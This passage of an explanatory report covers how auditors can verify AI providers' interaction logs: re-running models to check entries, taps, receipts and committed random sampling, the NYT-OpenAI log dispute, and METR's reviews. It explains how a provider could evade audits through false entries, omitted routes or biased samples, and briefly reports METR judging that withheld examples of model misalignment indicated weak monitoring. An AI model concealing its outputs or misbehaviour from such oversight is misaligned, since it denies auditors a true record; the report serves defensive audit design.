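If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the copy's totals are 12.40 for "cat", 12.38 for "dog" and 4.10 for "piano". If the log contains "dog", the difference is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain, but if it contains "piano", the difference is 8.30, which rounding could hardly explain. The method caps very large differences so that one extreme value does not dominate the average.

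Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They collected about a million tokens from each model in each of nine set-ups. Some were honest but used different chips or software, and others had a deliberate fault. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. Where they differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

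One of the faults was a compressed version of the model that stored each weight in four bits to save money. The method distinguished it from the honest model within 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subtler faults took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The smallest, such as raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, were hard to detect in the largest model when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips.

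The most relevant test for a false log entry is the one in which the provider used the wrong seed, so the text was something the model might well have written but not what it should have written on that occasion. For the two smaller models, detection took about 100 to 500 tokens, so an auditor could probably catch a single false answer of a few paragraphs. A one-line refusal might be too short to judge alone. For subtle faults, the method needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, and it can then show that a batch has a fault but not which entry is wrong.

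Re-running the model is cheap, at a few dollars per million tokens. The auditor also needs the model's weights, which is a greater obstacle because most leading companies keep them secret. The check would have to take place somewhere both sides trust, such as the closed facility that Cankaya proposes. The auditor must also know exactly how the provider chooses tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues have not tested some common methods of speeding this up.

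Other methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, detects the four-bit model from just two tokens. But it has a serious weakness as a check on logs, because a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and record the resulting values. Those values would match perfectly even though the model never generated the text.

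*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a model's output without re-running the whole calculation. The provider commits to every intermediate value, and the auditor checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. Producing the proof takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier cryptographic proofs. One suggested use is against "fairwashing", in which a provider gives users a biased model and shows auditors an unbiased one.

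### What re-running takes for granted

Rinberg and colleagues use the same re-running technique to catch an intruder who smuggles out a model's weights inside its answers. One of their assumptions is that a secure log records every input, output and seed that passes between the model's servers and the outside world. They write that an attacker who could keep some outputs out of the log would evade detection. Re-running therefore tests whether the log's entries are true but not whether the log is complete, because the auditor re-runs only the interactions that were logged.

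The same assumption also limits what re-running can establish about an entry. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a log could contain what the model would have produced while the servers sent out something else. A provider can also replace the request. For example, it could answer a user's request for a sexualized picture, then ask the model for a picture of a lighthouse and log that request and response instead. Re-running would confirm the entry even though no user asked for a lighthouse, because the model did produce that response to the logged request.

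Rinberg and colleagues' assumption is reasonable for their purpose, because they suspect an intruder who has taken over the servers that run the model but not the separate server that writes the log. When the provider is the suspect, it controls the log server too, so the auditor needs outside evidence of what the user sent and received, such as a receipt or a tap's hash.

### The four designs compared

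The table shows whether each of the four designs detects the four omissions, crash losses and split views. "Only if" means the design detects the omission only under the stated condition. Every condition in the last column also requires the verifier to challenge a hash that covers the interaction.

| Omission | Provider's own records | Public append-only log | Receipts | Recording at an unavoidable point |
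|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second service route | Missed | Only if recipients refuse answers that lack an inclusion promise | Only if a customer reports a missing receipt | Only if the route crosses a tap |
| Customer who keeps no receipt | Missed | Missed | Only if an agent called an outside service that kept a record | Only if the traffic crosses a tap |
| Use inside the company | Missed | Missed | Only if an agent called an outside service that kept a record | Only if the traffic crosses a tap, or every server has attested hardware |
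| False entry | Only if it fails a re-run | Only if it fails a re-run | Only if the holder checks the receipt | Only if the verifier compares the traffic with the log |
| Loss in a crash | Detected | Only if the entry had already reached the log | Only if the holder checks the receipt | Only if the verifier compares the traffic with the log |
| Split view | Only if two readers compare hashes | Only if enough witnesses are honest | Only if holders compare tree heads | Only if the verifier's version lacks the entry |

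The only "Detected" result assumes an honest provider that stores each attempt before it answers, as Kamimura and Shaw recommend. The provider's own records work best here because nobody is deliberately hiding the interactions lost in a crash.

A public log can expose a route that bypasses it only if customers' software rejects unlogged answers, as browsers reject unlogged certificates. A customer who has agreed to leave no record will switch that check off.

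A tap can reveal a split view even though it keeps no copy of the log. If the provider shows the verifier a version without a certain conversation, the tap will still have hashed that conversation, and a challenge will turn up the missing interaction. But if the verifier has the full version and someone else has the shortened one, the tap reveals nothing.

Receipts and a public log have to be used together, because receipt holders need a fixed list to search, and only people who know what should be in that list can notice an omission. The combination covers interactions with ordinary customers well, but it misses those with colluding customers and most internal use.

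Taps fill much of that gap, and receipts make up for two weaknesses of taps. If the provider serves a customer from an undeclared data centre, no tap records the traffic, but the customer can still notice that no receipt has arrived. The verifier can also learn from a user's complaint when the interaction took place, and then challenge the hashes from that minute instead of making 90,000 random challenges. A matching hash from the tap in turn supports the user's complaint, even if the provider withheld the receipt.

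The provider's own records are also useful alongside taps. If they show that a server failed at 14:05 with 300 attempts under way, the verifier has an explanation for missing entries at that time and can concentrate on the other gaps.

The cheapest combination of two designs is the provider's own records with a public log, and companies will probably adopt it first. It handles crashes and later deletion well. But it is barely better than either design alone when a provider deliberately uses a second route, colludes with a customer or hides its staff's use, because both designs depend on the provider to submit the interaction.

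All four designs together can still miss an employee or a colluding customer who uses the model on a server that no verifier knows about. If the model calls no outside service, the only evidence may be testimony from someone who took part.

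## Who chooses which entries the auditor reads

Auditors read samples because nobody can read a million conversations a day. A provider that picks the sample can leave out its worst answers and so mislead the auditor, even if the log is complete.

### Samples chosen to look fair

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) describes this trick being used by a company that publishes some of its past decisions as evidence that it treats people fairly. Outsiders run an auditing tool on the published data to measure fairness. Fukuchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks a fair-looking subset of an unfair company's decisions. They found the fraud hard to detect, both in theory and in experiments.

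An AI provider could do the same with its log. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for dangerous instructions in English and 10,000 in Spanish. It refuses 95 percent of the English requests but only 80 percent of the Spanish ones. A regulator asks for 1,000 examples in each language. A random sample of the Spanish requests would contain about 800 refusals. The provider instead picks 950 of its 8,000 Spanish refusals and 50 of the 2,000 Spanish requests it answered, so the sample shows the same 95 percent refusal rate as English. Every entry in the sample is genuine and has a valid inclusion proof.

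The regulator could check whether the sample resembles the rest of the log, but this will catch the provider only on a feature that the regulator knows about from another source and the provider forgot to match. If the regulator knows that a third of the Spanish requests were about medicines, for example, it can count how many in the sample were. The provider has 8,000 refusals to choose from, so it can match that figure, along with the time of day and the length of the messages. Proof that the right model produced each answer, which Anchuri and colleagues suggest as a defence against "fairwashing", would not help, because the provider here runs one model for everybody and cheats only in which entries it shows.

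### Commit, draw, open

The remedy is to fix the whole log before anyone knows which entries the auditor will read.

1. The provider puts a commitment to every interaction in an append-only log and publishes a tree head, which states how many entries there are.
2. The auditor then draws entry numbers at random.
3. For each number drawn, the provider opens the commitment and supplies an inclusion proof.
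4. The auditor checks both, reads the text, and records any entry that the provider cannot open.

The provider must publish the tree head before it learns the numbers. Otherwise, it could write harmless entries for exactly those positions. It also must not replace an entry it cannot open with another, because it would then be choosing part of the sample.

An auditor can generate the random numbers alone, but if the provider pays the auditor, the public may wonder whether the draw was random. A coin-flip protocol avoids this problem, and Cankaya and colleagues use one for some of the random numbers in their gateway device. In a simple version, the auditor and the provider each pick a secret number and publish a commitment to it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them. With a log of 1,000,000 entries, if the auditor picked 734,112 and the provider 588,403, the sum is 1,322,515. Because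 this is larger than the log, they subtract 1,000,000 to get entry 322,515. The result is random as long as at least one of them picked at random. Whoever reveals second could see an unwelcome result and refuse to reveal their number, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed audit.

### How many entries to draw

Random draws follow the same formula as Chrome's random checks. If a share $p$ of the entries is faulty and the auditor draws $k$ entries, the chance of finding at least one faulty entry is

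$1 - (1 - p)^k$

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1 percent of records are false and the auditor draws 3,200 records. The chance of missing every false record is $0.999^{3200}$, or about 4 percent, so the auditor has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. As with undercover tests, this chance does not depend on the size of the log.

Rare faults take far more work.

| Share of entries that are faulty | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
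|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

The number of draws an auditor needs is roughly three divided by the share of faulty entries. If one entry in 100,000 is faulty, that is 300,000 draws. An auditor who never draws the same entry twice needs fewer, about 259,000 for a log of a million entries with ten faults.

The rule also gives the right way to read a clean result. If an auditor draws 3,200 entries from a log of a million and finds nothing wrong, the log could still contain around 900 false entries. The auditor should therefore report that the fault rate is probably below 0.1 percent, rather than simply that no faults were found, as a provider would be tempted to announce.

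These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false entry drawn, which may require a re-run or a receipt. An auditor who recognises only half of the false entries needs twice as many draws.

An auditor would have to draw about 60,000 entries at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of fifty false entries among a million. As with undercover tests, the auditor can draw far fewer by concentrating on the kinds of request that a provider would want to hide. However, the provider labels the entries by kind, and could label the fifty false ones as cooking questions. The auditor should therefore also draw entries from the other groups and check that their labels are right.

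### A list that the provider did not write

Random sampling from a log cannot find an interaction that is not in the log. If a provider has logged 999,000 of a million interactions, an auditor who samples from that log will never draw one of the missing thousand, however large the sample.

The auditor therefore has to sample items from an independent record and look for each one in the log. That record could be hashes from a network tap, receipts that users and outside services hold, or a firm's mail gateway records. If it covers all million interactions, 0.1 percent of its items have no log entry, and 3,200 draws have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya and colleagues can apply the formula to a whole data centre because their taps supply the record.

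An audit that samples only from the log can be random and still provide no evidence that the log is complete, just as a sample from a company's own sales ledger can't include sales the company never recorded.

An independent record may also cover only part of the provider's traffic. If 40 percent of users keep receipts, the auditor can use a sample of those receipts to draw conclusions only about those users, since the provider may have treated the other 60 percent differently.

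### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

In a lawsuit against OpenAI, outsiders needed a sample from a log that nobody had committed to beforehand. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses old conversations for storage and can then search only limited details such as the date, so it would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every mention of the newspaper. In May 2025 the plaintiffs proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million but eventually accepted 20 million. In August they gave OpenAI a list of the nearly 20 million conversations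 they had chosen, using metadata that OpenAI had supplied.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs then disagreed about how much of the sample the plaintiffs could read. OpenAI proposed to run search terms over the 20 million conversations and hand over only those related to the plaintiffs' articles. The plaintiffs estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI argued that the rest were private and had no bearing on the case. In a letter to the court, News Plaintiffs (2025) called the concern for privacy a pretext for withholding evidence.

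Both sides had a point. More than 99.99 percent of the people whose conversations were in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. But a search finds only conversations that match its terms, and people who see only the results cannot tell what it missed. For example, a search for the newspaper's name would miss a conversation in which ChatGPT repeated three paragraphs of an article without naming the newspaper.

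A random check of the conversations that the search left out would have been a reasonable compromise, but it would have had to be large. If the search had missed all the relevant conversations, the plaintiffs would have needed between 50,000 and 300,000 random draws for a 95 percent chance of finding even one of them. That is a lot to read, but it would have exposed at most 1.5 percent of the sample.

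Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence, sided with the plaintiffs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing details that could identify users. Wang cited a similar case, in which music publishers had obtained an entire sample of five million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had offered those records voluntarily.

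On 5 January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's search proposal, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome way of producing the evidence.

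In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a further 88 million conversations, which Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A sample without them would have left out some of the evidence most useful to the plaintiffs.

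### What the plaintiffs could not choose

The plaintiffs picked the 20 million conversations themselves, but only from those OpenAI had kept and listed. The sample covers ordinary consumer use from December 2022 to November 2024. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, chats that users deleted, and business customers' ChatGPT Enterprise logs.

OpenAI's deletion of logs had been before the court since January 2025. In May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. OpenAI opposed the requirement, arguing that it overrode users' choices, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it has since restored users' control over their chats.

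In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. Their motion, by News Plaintiffs (2026), makes these allegations about the logs:

- OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, including some after Wang's order, and destroyed nearly all logs from its programming interface.
- It replaced more than a million of the conversations that the plaintiffs had picked, because it had deleted the originals. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.
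- The replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up web pages to answer a question, the kind most likely to draw on news articles.
- In December 2025 it delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions. A version with fewer followed in January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.
- All along, it had a separate set of 78 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details.

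These are the plaintiffs' claims, though the court has agreed with them about the redactions. Wang said at a hearing that the redactions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI told the court that the 78 million conversations were copies from the same pool as the sample and contained nothing the pool lacked. In August it accused the plaintiffs of trying to "rewrite history" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In early November the case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide it without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

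Commitments would have easily settled part of this dispute. If OpenAI had published one for each conversation as it took place, the plaintiffs could have drawn their sample from a list that nobody could shorten afterwards. A sampled conversation that OpenAI had since deleted would have stayed in the sample as an entry that nobody could open, instead of being replaced, and both sides could have counted these entries. They would still have argued about why OpenAI deleted the conversations, and about any that it never put on the list.

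### Opening an entry without exposing the user

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. People tell chatbots much more than they type into a search box, and even searches can identify someone. OpenAI notes in its filing that in 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from the searches alone.

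An auditor often needs only part of an entry. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, an Internet-Draft by Reilly (2026), commits to each field of a record separately so that its owner can open one and keep the others closed. For a field with name $n$ and value $v$, the commitment is

$c = H(n || 0x00 || s || 0x00 || v)$

where $s$ is a salt, a random string of at least 128 bits that the owner never uses twice. Including the field's name stops the owner from passing off the value of one field as the value of another. A Merkle tree then joins the commitments of all the fields under one root.

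The salt matters even more for a single field than for a whole conversation, because an outcome field might have only three possible values to guess: refused, generated or failed. With the salt, an outsider would also have to guess which of about 3.4 × 10^38 random strings was used.

Reilly's draft covers an inventory of a company's AI systems and is explicitly "not a request log", but the same construction would suit one. An auditor could draw 100,000 entries and open only the time, the type of request and the outcome, then open the full text of a few hundred chosen at random within each type. The auditor would read very few users' conversations but could still check whether the labels matched the text. The auditor has to choose which fields to open, because a provider that made this choice could select what the auditor sees within each entry, just as it could select which entries to show.

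Reilly also lists omission among the risks. To address it, the draft has the operator regularly sign a statement describing what the register should cover and how the operator searched for systems that belong in it. This makes it easier to hold someone responsible for a false claim, but still relies on the operator to report truthfully.

### Deleted conversations

Users may have a right to make a provider delete their conversations, and a provider can use that right as an excuse to delete records it doesn't want an auditor to read. In Reilly's design, the owner deletes a value by destroying it and its salt, and adds a record of the deletion. The commitment remains, so every hash and inclusion proof still works, but nobody can recover the text or test a guess at it against the commitment.

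Suppose users delete 5 percent of a million logged conversations. An auditor who draws 3,200 entries will be unable to open about 160 of them. If the provider can mark any entry as deleted by its user, it could hide its fifty worst answers among the 50,000 deleted entries, and the auditor would never read them. The auditor should report the 160 as unknown rather than leave them out of the count, because a clean result for the other 3,040 is not evidence about what the provider deleted.

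To narrow this gap, the auditor should require the provider to show a deletion request that the user signed, as in the chat transcripts of Xing and colleagues. The auditor can also compare deletion rates between types of request. If users deleted 5 percent of conversations overall but 60 percent of requests for pictures of real people, the difference needs an explanation. The provider may have done nothing wrong, since people who make such requests have their own reasons to delete them.

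Drawing the sample soon after the interactions take place helps most. OpenAI told the court in May 2026 that even conversations marked for deletion are kept for 30 days, according to a transcript that News Plaintiffs quote. If a provider had that policy, an auditor who drew a sample every week could open nearly every sampled entry before its text was deleted. The provider would have to preserve the sampled entries until the auditor had finished, and some users would object to a stranger reading what they had asked the company to delete. The auditor could meet part of that objection by opening only the outcome and the type of request.

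There is no such window when a customer's contract forbids the provider to keep its text. But after logging a commitment, the provider could give the text and the salt to the customer instead of destroying them. When the auditor draws one of these entries, the customer opens it. An honest customer loses little by this, but one colluding with the provider will claim to have lost the file.

### What outside reviewers can read now

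Outside reviewers of AI companies already see material that the public does not, but they depend on the companies to supply it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, using the published report, outside research, its own tests of the model, and nonpublic evidence from Anthropic that included a fuller version of the report. METR lists what it received, so readers can at least judge how much its conclusions rest on material they cannot see. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of another Anthropic risk report, each with an appendix on how it did the review.

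In October 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves credit for sharing examples that counted against it. A less candid company could have withheld them from METR too, and METR would have had no list to request them from.

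In its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also says that the companies' redactions before publication hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This protects readers against a company that edits the reviewer's findings, but METR can vouch only for material it saw.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each must also set up an internal team for the same purpose (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The accord that sets the deadline is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026).

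Each company will hire its own auditor, so the contract's terms will matter a great deal. An auditor who receives a folder of transcripts will be in much the same position as the regulator with the 1,000 Spanish examples. A better contract would let the auditor draw entries at random from a log the company had already committed to, and require the company to open them within days. It would also give the auditor another party's records, such as the cloud company's traffic records, and let the auditor publish how many items in them had no entry in the log.
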